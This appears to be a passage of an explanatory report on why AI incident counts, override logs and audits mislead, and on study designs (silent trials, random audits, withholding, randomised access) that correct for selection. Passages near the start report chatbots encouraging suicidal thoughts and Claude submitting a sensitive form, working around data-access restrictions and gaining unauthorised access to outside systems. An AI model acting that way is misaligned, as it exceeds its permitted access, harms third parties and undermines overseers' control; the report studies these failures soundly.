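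Incident databases can miss nearly all cases of a common but private harm. Mengesha and colleagues looked at conversations in which US users sought support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged the thoughts or behavior, or failed to discourage them. After removing duplicates and general articles from the OECD's database, they found one individual case from 2024 and three from 2025. They estimated that there were 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. These estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures for its own models to all chatbots. But even if they were a hundred times too high, the database would contain only a tiny fraction of the cases.

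#### Incidents found months later

Recent periods can look safer than they were because nobody has found all the incidents yet. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes cases in which the company's AI model, Claude, took actions on real websites and servers that it should not have taken. For example, it submitted a sensitive form and worked around restrictions on data access. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it had identified "to date" had minimal real-world impact.

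More cases can turn up later, as happened with the more serious incidents described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The search had missed some transcripts, and when Anthropic found them in August, it identified a fourth incident, which had taken place in January. A chart of incidents by date would have omitted it for seven months.

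Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or worse severity. This is reassuring, but four in 481 million is not a meaningful failure rate, because only 9.2 million of the transcripts passed a first scan for signs of internet access, and without access Claude could not have entered an outside system. Claude itself carried out the second stage of the search, so it may have missed behaviour it did not recognise as a problem.

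### Logging failures that people catch

Safety researchers use the term "near miss" for a failure that people catch before it causes harm. If people also recorded near misses, systems A and B would no longer look the same, because A's log would contain 9,900 of them and B's would contain 900.

The AI Incident Database already accepts cases of "near harm", and the OECD's database lists hazards that could plausibly lead to incidents. But journalists are unlikely to hear about a mistake that a clinician or programmer quietly corrected. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insurance for AI agents, proposes a voluntary, anonymised reporting database run by NIST, the US standards agency, and modelled on the system NASA runs for aviation. It also recommends compulsory disclosure of severe incidents and a database shared by insurers.

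Anonymity should make people more willing to admit mistakes, but a voluntary system still counts only what people choose to report. If A's users catch 9,900 failures and report 5% of them, while B's users catch 900 and report 60%, the database will contain 495 reports about A and 540 about B. A rise in reports may also mean staff have become more willing to report failures, so a company that treats every rise as bad news will discourage reporting.

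Automatic logging avoids this problem but records interventions whether or not the system failed. A driver may take over to leave the motorway, just as a doctor may override an alert without disagreeing with it. Someone therefore has to review at least a sample of the interventions, as Wang and Zhou did. Neither kind of log includes failures that nobody noticed, so even a long list of near misses can't show what share of failures people catch.

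### "Few incidents, so the system is safe"

This argument holds only if people have used the system enough for failures to show up. Tesla reports that its engineering fleet drove more than 793,000 miles with Full Self-Driving in eight European countries without a collision due to the system's performance. At the crash rate Tesla reported for manual driving with active safety features in early 2021, drivers would average about 0.4 airbag-level crashes over that distance, and about two times in three they would have none.

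As a rule of thumb, if a system has no incidents in n uses, its true rate could still be as high as 3 / n, because a system with that rate would have a 5% chance of producing none. For Tesla's test, that upper limit is 3.8 crashes per million miles, nearly eight times the manual rate. The test provides stronger evidence about minor collisions, which are more common.

The argument also depends on someone noticing and reporting the failures, which is reasonable to assume for airbag crashes but not for bad advice in a private conversation. And it depends on people continuing to catch the same share of failures. If the share caught falls from 99% to 98%, system A's uncaught failures double from 100 to 200. For system B, a fall from 90% to 89% adds only 10. A small lapse in attention can therefore make a good record much worse if the system depends heavily on human checks.

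These assumptions are most plausible when the amount of use is large and known, reporting is compulsory, and no user is there to correct mistakes. Waymo's driverless cars nearly meet these criteria, so their low crash rate is good evidence that they are safe in the conditions where they operate.

### "More incidents, so it is getting worse"

A rising count is evidence that a system is getting worse only if changes in the other factors don't explain the rise. NHTSA recorded 537 incidents involving automated driving systems in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that vehicles with these systems drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. Incidents rose by 90%, but the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles.

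The mileage for 2025 is uncertain because it depends on Waymo's share of the total, which the researchers' sources put at 49% or 68%. The researchers used the average. Using either figure alone would put the 2025 rate between about 4.4 and 7.5, still below the 2024 rate, so the conclusion that the rate fell looks fairly secure. The total number of incidents still rose, though some of the journeys replaced trips by human drivers, who would also have had crashes.

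Evidence that AI in general is becoming safer per use is much weaker. Trout and colleagues combined several measures of incidents and of usage for chatbots and other advanced AI. From 2023 to 2025, their incident index grew 3.8-fold and their usage index 19-fold, so incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80%. But if the share of incidents that people report had fallen from 10% to 2%, that would produce the same drop without any improvement in safety. The researchers suspect that underreporting has grown as AI has become routine.

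The incident index also includes lawsuits, banned accounts and removed content, so it partly reflects how readily people sue and how strictly companies enforce their rules. A narrower comparison for OpenAI shows a much smaller improvement. Between 2024 and 2025, its moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while daily messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by about 12%.

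Improving an AI can increase incidents per use if its users respond by checking its work less carefully. Suppose a new version of system A fails in 1 use out of 200, half as often as before, and its users now catch 97% of its failures instead of 99%. Uncaught failures then rise from 100 to 150 per million uses.

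## Study designs that measure or remove the selection

Incident counts and override logs are by-products of people's work, so analysts have to guess at what is missing from them. Researchers who plan ahead can decide which cases to count before anyone responds to a recommendation. They can hide the AI's output from everyone, have reviewers check a random sample of it, withhold it at random, randomise who has access to it, or choose the tasks themselves.

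### Silent mode

In silent mode, an AI system runs on live cases without showing its output to anyone, so users can't accept, ignore or act on its advice. It can also run on every case, so users don't choose when to consult it.

In 2020, a team in Toronto used silent mode to test a model that predicted from ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys which kidneys had an obstruction that would need surgery. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) reports the results.

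| | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random fifth of the original data | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial, 523 kidneys | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Same kidneys, after a correction | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Second silent trial, 711 kidneys | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

In the first silent trial, the model classified every kidney as obstructed. The team suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than those in the original data, but adding each patient's age and which kidney was imaged as inputs raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main problem was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Converting the new ones to JPEG restored most of the performance. Because the team developed this correction using data from the first trial, the second trial is the fairer test. Only 75 of its 711 kidneys were obstructed, so at these rates about one in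 five kidneys flagged as obstructed would have been flagged correctly.

Silent mode does not remove all selection. In this study, a kidney counted as obstructed if the patient eventually had surgery. The AI could not influence the surgeons, but if they operated on a child who didn't need it, a prediction of obstruction would still count as correct. In a bail court, a silent-mode study would still have no outcomes for the people judges jailed.

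The main drawback of a silent test is the time it takes, during which nobody benefits from the AI. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes one at a children's hospital that took six months and covered 1,052 admissions. Silent tests also involve paperwork. According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, silent studies in the United States typically qualify for a faster ethics review, but the ethics board must formally determine whether the system is a medical device, which can bring further requirements.

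A more basic objection is that silent mode doesn't show how people will respond to the AI. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, language models did far better alone than people did with the models' help, and a silent test would have measured only how the models did alone.

Defenders of silent mode usually reply that it is one stage of several. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends following it with studies of how clinicians use the tool, including overrides and automation bias, and then with a randomised trial. A silent test can also show how much room there is for improvement. If clinicians already do what the AI would recommend in 95% of cases, its recommendations can improve only about 5% of decisions.

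### Random audits

An audit can measure an AI's accuracy while it is in use. Reviewers check separate random samples of accepted and rejected recommendations, without knowing which ones users accepted.

Suppose users accept 34% of recommendations, and reviewers check 400 accepted and 400 rejected ones.

| | Share of all recommendations | Checked | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 34% | 400 | 352 | 88% |
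| Rejected | 66% | 400 | 180 | 45% |

The overall accuracy is the average of the two rates, weighted by each group's share of all recommendations:

0.34 × 0.88 + 0.66 × 0.45 = 59.6%

The margin of error at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(0.34² × 0.88 × 0.12 / 400 + 0.66² × 0.45 × 0.55 / 400) = 3.4 percentage points

If the reviewers had checked only the 400 accepted recommendations, they would have reported an accuracy of 88% with a margin of error of 3.2 points. That estimate is 28 points too high, and it looks slightly more precise than the correct one. If they had checked both groups without weighting the results, they would have reported 66.5% (532 of 800), which is also wrong.

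The same 800 checks show how well users tell good advice from bad. Users accepted about 50% of the correct recommendations (0.299 / 0.596) and 10% of the wrong ones (0.041 / 0.404). These match a and b for assistant A, the code assistant whose accuracy nobody could work out from its acceptance rate. If the company cares only about overall accuracy, it should check more of the rejected recommendations, because there are more of them and their quality is less certain. Checking 200 accepted and 600 rejected recommendations reduces the margin of error to 3.0 points.

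Reviewers who know that a colleague rejected a recommendation may look harder for something wrong with it. If this led them to mark 35% of the rejected recommendations correct instead of 45%, the estimate of overall accuracy would fall to 53%. This bias would be about twice the margin of sampling error, and a larger sample would not reduce it.

The panel in the Penda trial judged red alerts whether or not clinicians had followed them. But it also judged the clinicians' responses, so its members presumably knew what each clinician had done, which could have influenced how they judged the alerts. The reviewers in *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults* had less information that could bias them. Ten clinicians each reviewed 80 randomly assigned patient encounters, with a list of diagnoses and orders, without knowing whether the list came from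 one of two models or from the care the patient had actually received. They marked the items they disagreed with and added any that were missing.

Each of those clinicians received $1,000, or $12.50 per encounter. At that rate, an audit of 800 recommendations would cost $10,000 in fees, or $20,000 if two reviewers checked each one.

#### When reviewers can be wrong

An audit needs a standard of truth, and reviewers may not have one. The physicians who rated visits in the 2025 Penda study, for example, often disagreed. Suppose reviewers approve 95% of correct recommendations but also 30% of wrong ones. If the true accuracy is 60%, they will approve

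0.60 × 95% + 0.40 × 30% = 69%

An analyst who knows the two approval rates can reverse the calculation: (69 − 30) / (95 − 30) = 60%. To estimate those rates, the reviewers could also judge some cases in which the correct answer is known from a biopsy or a later test. Such cases may be easier or harder than the rest, so the correction is approximate.

Reviewers' mistakes matter less when a company compares two versions of its AI. If reviewers approve the same share of correct recommendations and the same share of incorrect ones for both versions, a true improvement of 10 points will appear as 6.5 points, which is too small but in the right direction. The comparison fails if the new version's mistakes are more persuasive, because reviewers will then approve a larger share of them.

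Language models could make audits much cheaper. *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, is paying for a framework in which a panel of language models evaluates AI-written radiology reports across a million exams. The contract works out at $1.29 per exam. But language models can miss the same things as the system they are judging.

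An audit of accepted and rejected recommendations also leaves out recommendations that a display rule hid and cases that nobody gave to the AI. A company can add the hidden recommendations as a third group. To include the other cases, it would first have to run the AI on their saved records.

### Random withholding

When an AI's advice changes what happens to patients, a hospital can measure the AI's accuracy by withholding its output for a few randomly chosen patients. Ansari and colleagues describe this as a perpetual or recurring randomised trial. These patients' outcomes show how often the predicted event occurs when nobody acts on the prediction, and comparing them with other patients' outcomes shows what difference the output makes.

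In the earlier septic shock example, acting on 100 alerts prevented 16 cases. If the hospital withheld 100 alerts, it would learn the alert's true predictive value to within about 10 percentage points, but it would also allow about 16 preventable cases of septic shock.

Ansari and colleagues raise this ethical objection themselves. Once clinicians rely on a tool and it becomes part of standard care, patients without its output may be at risk or lose their fair share of attention. The objection is strong when people know the tool is effective, but often they don't. *Before Sepsis Strikes* (Alghoul, Alabid and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of AI models that predict sepsis and related complications after abdominal surgery. None had prospectively tested whether model-guided care improved patients' outcomes. Withholding such a model's output might harm patients, make no difference or spare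 them unnecessary treatment.

The best time to withhold alerts is therefore when a tool is new, and the study should have a rule for stopping early if one group does clearly better. A hospital can also limit the risk by withholding alerts only for patients just above the alert threshold, who have the lowest predicted danger of those flagged, although the result will then apply only to similar patients. If the hospital can't install the tool everywhere at once, it can choose at random which wards get it first.

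The alternatives to withholding also have problems. Ansari and colleagues point out that a hospital can't judge a model only by whether patients do better after it is introduced. Outcomes may fail to improve because clinicians distrusted a good model or had no effective treatment to offer, and they may improve because of the season or another change in care. Adding treatment to the model as an input can make matters worse. Sicker patients get more treatment, so the model may learn to associate treatment with danger and raise its predicted risk for patients whom treatment protected. Ansari and colleagues propose a correction that requires no withholding, but it assumes there is no unmeasured confounding.

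Researchers have withheld real recommendations in courts and clinics. The Wisconsin bail study found no significant improvement in judges' decisions when they saw the algorithm's recommendation. The trial of the kidney disease alert found that more patients received a recommended order when doctors saw the alert.

Withholding AI output case by case may not recreate care without AI. Clinicians at Penda learned from earlier alerts to avoid some mistakes, and they would presumably have avoided them in visits without alerts too. A missing alert may also mislead clinicians. In the experiment on respiratory failure, they missed more needed treatments when predictions were withheld than when they had no AI at all. Withholding the output from whole clinics for the length of a trial avoids most of these problems, but it requires many more patients for an equally precise result.

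### Randomising access

Researchers can randomly assign access to an AI and let those who have access use it as they like. Comparing everyone who had access with everyone who did not gives the effect of access. People's choice of cases doesn't bias this comparison, because it includes the cases they chose not to give to the AI. Researchers could also remove the selection by requiring people to use the AI on every case, but they would learn little about ordinary work.

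The effect of use is the difference the AI makes for the people who use it. Suppose a hospital group gives half its doctors access to a diagnostic AI, and 60% of those doctors use it.

| Correct diagnoses | Doctors who use the AI if they have access (60%) | Doctors who don't (40%) | All doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without access | 85% | 72.5% | 80% |
| With access | 90% | 72.5% | 83% |

The effect of access is 3 percentage points. Only 60% of the doctors with access contributed to it, so the effect of use is 3 / 0.6 = 5 points. An analyst who compared users with non-users would get 17.5 points, mostly because the better doctors chose to use the AI. In a real trial, the analyst can't see the 85% in the table, because nobody knows which of the doctors without access would have used the AI. The general formula doesn't need it:

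effect of use = (average outcome with access − average outcome without access) / (share using the AI with access − share using it without access)

If 10% of the doctors without official access had used a similar AI on their phones, the same 3-point difference would imply that using the AI had an effect of 3 / 0.5 = 6 points.

The formula assumes that access makes a difference only through use. If the non-users with access learned from colleagues who used the AI and got one more diagnosis in a hundred right, the effect of access would be 3.4 points, and the formula would give 5.7 instead of 5. The assumption is especially doubtful when "use" means following advice. For example, it would be wrong to divide the Penda trial's result by the share of advice that clinicians fully followed, because advice they partly followed can also affect patients.

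The effect of access is usually more relevant to a hospital deciding whether to buy the AI, since some of its doctors will ignore it. The effect of use applies only to people who use the AI when they get access, so it doesn't predict what would happen if managers made the other 40% use it.

METR found in early 2025 that allowing developers to use AI increased task time by 19%. Randomizing access doesn't stop people from keeping cases out of the experiment, as developers did in METR's next one.

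Trials are also expensive and often not very good. *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes* cites a review of 39 randomised trials of AI tools in medicine. The results favoured the AI in 77% of the trials, but 59% took place at a single centre, and the reviewers rated only about one in five as having a low overall risk of bias. A tool that works where it was developed may do worse at other hospitals, and random assignment within one hospital won't reveal this.

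### Fixed task sets

Researchers can also stop users from choosing their cases by giving everyone the same tasks. If the tasks have known answers, no outcomes are missing, and the advice can't change the right answer. METR used a single fixed task in its 2026 pilot, in which people with the newer of two models worked about 1.8 times as fast.

Fixed tasks may not resemble real work. The Toronto kidney model, for example, scored 0.90 on a fixed set from its own hospital's records but 0.50 on the next patients. The FDA is considering fixed benchmarks for medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text or other content. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, explains that such benchmarks may miss problems with user interaction, workflow or the patient population. The agency is therefore also considering tests under clinical conditions.

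Researchers can make a study's tasks more representative by drawing them at random from real work, including work for which nobody consulted the AI. If they include extra hard tasks, they can weight the results afterwards to match the mix in real work. Suppose an AI gets 95% of routine tasks and 60% of hard ones right. Its score on an even mix is 77.5%, but if 90% of real work is routine, its expected accuracy there is 91.5%. Weighting can't correct for kinds of task that the study leaves out, or for people being more careful when they know researchers are watching.

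Fixed tasks also go out of date because work changes and developers may train new models on published tasks. People then have to write replacements and agree on the answers. A company can keep some tasks secret and replace a share of them each year, but replacing tasks makes scores from different years harder to compare.

### What a log must keep

Analysts can correct for selection later only if the log contains what the correction needs.

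| What to log | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Every eligible case, including those nobody gave to the AI | Comparing the cases people gave to the AI with the rest |
| The information available when the AI ran | Adjusting for differences between cases, and rerunning a new version on old ones |
| The version of the AI, its instructions and the display rule | Telling a better model from a stricter display rule |
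| Every recommendation, shown or hidden, with the AI's confidence | Auditing what users never saw |
| The probability of showing it, and any random assignment | Reweighting, and analysing experiments |
| Who saw it and when, and what they had decided beforehand | Telling a rejected recommendation from an unseen one, and influence from agreement |
| Whether the person accepted all of it, accepted part, edited it, dismissed it or ignored it | Applying different definitions of acceptance |
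| What the person finally did, including any treatment | Correcting for outcomes that the advice changed |
| The outcome, who established it and how, or why it is missing | Calculating bounds, and judging whether reweighting is reasonable |
| Which cases reviewers checked, and the probability of choosing each | Weighting an audit |

The probabilities are the easiest to forget and among the hardest to reconstruct. Without them, an analyst can't reweight the recommendations that users saw.

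An analyst with a complete log can still reach a wrong conclusion by asking the wrong question. Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract" for comparing deployed systems using operational data. Before interpreting the data, analysts would have to specify the capability they want to measure, the outcome that represents it, the opportunities for that outcome to occur, the conditions of use, how the data came about and what the comparison is. They also point out that the company running a system usually has the best data on it but has an interest in the result, so outsiders need to see the company's definitions and assumptions.

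Such logs also record in detail how individual employees work. Replacing names with codes makes the logs less intrusive while still letting analysts compare one person's decisions over time.

### What regulators have asked for

Over 2025 and 2026, the FDA has mostly asked about monitoring. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) noted that companies evaluate many AI medical devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, methods not designed to predict behaviour in changing real-world conditions. It asked which measures and data sources people use after deployment, how they balance expert review against automated monitoring, and what should trigger a closer look. It also asked how patterns of use affect a device's performance over time, which is the question closest to selective use.

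According to the trade magazine 24x7, the American Hospital Association wrote that monitoring should not be "overly burdensome and resource-intensive", and wanted any new standards to exclude decision support software that the law does not count as a medical device. Such an exclusion could leave out some of the alerts and advice that clinicians override.

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper's options for testing a device before sale include "shadow deployment", another name for silent mode. After sale, companies might periodically repeat benchmarks, watch for declining performance and have clinicians review samples of the device's output. Such a review would correct for selective acceptance only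 if the sample were random and included output that users had ignored.

The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before approving a device in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. This trade would make selection in the monitoring data a bigger problem, because those data would have to make up for weaker evidence before approval. Lenz, who advises companies on device regulation, says the agency has suggested this kind of trade before but has been reluctant to make it.

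Neither document is binding. The 2026 paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is among the FDA's priorities for new guidance in fiscal year 2027.

The FDA has also begun to pay for monitoring. On 3 December 2026, the non-profit ECRI (2026) announced a contract with the agency to track how AI devices perform in use. According to Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, ECRI will analyse 12 months of data, publish the results on public dashboards, and recruit hospitals until March 2027. Hospitals that join may well supervise their AI better than those that don't, in which case the dashboards will make the devices look safer than they are elsewhere.

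Researchers in a collaboration called Project CANAIRI are drafting more specific guidance on silent trials. Its leader, Melissa McCradden, would like such trials to be mandatory before hospitals adopt AI tools, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

California has expanded its reporting rules for automated vehicles beyond the old disengagement reports. Lin and colleagues warn that comparisons of data from before and after the change must allow for differences in what companies report.

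### Matching designs to selections

In the table, "yes" means that the selection doesn't distort what the design measures. Randomised access measures the effect of having access to the AI, not the AI's accuracy. "Partly" means that random assignment can reveal a difference in error rates, as it did in Wisconsin, but not the missing outcomes. The fixed task set has "yes" throughout only because the researchers chose the tasks in place of everyone else.

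| Design | Which cases people give to the AI | Which recommendations the system shows | Which recommendations people accept | Outcomes that a decision hides | Outcomes that the advice changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent mode | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Random audit | No | If the sample includes hidden ones | Yes | If reviewers can judge without the outcome | If reviewers can judge without the outcome |
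| Random withholding | No | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Randomised access | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Fixed task set | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
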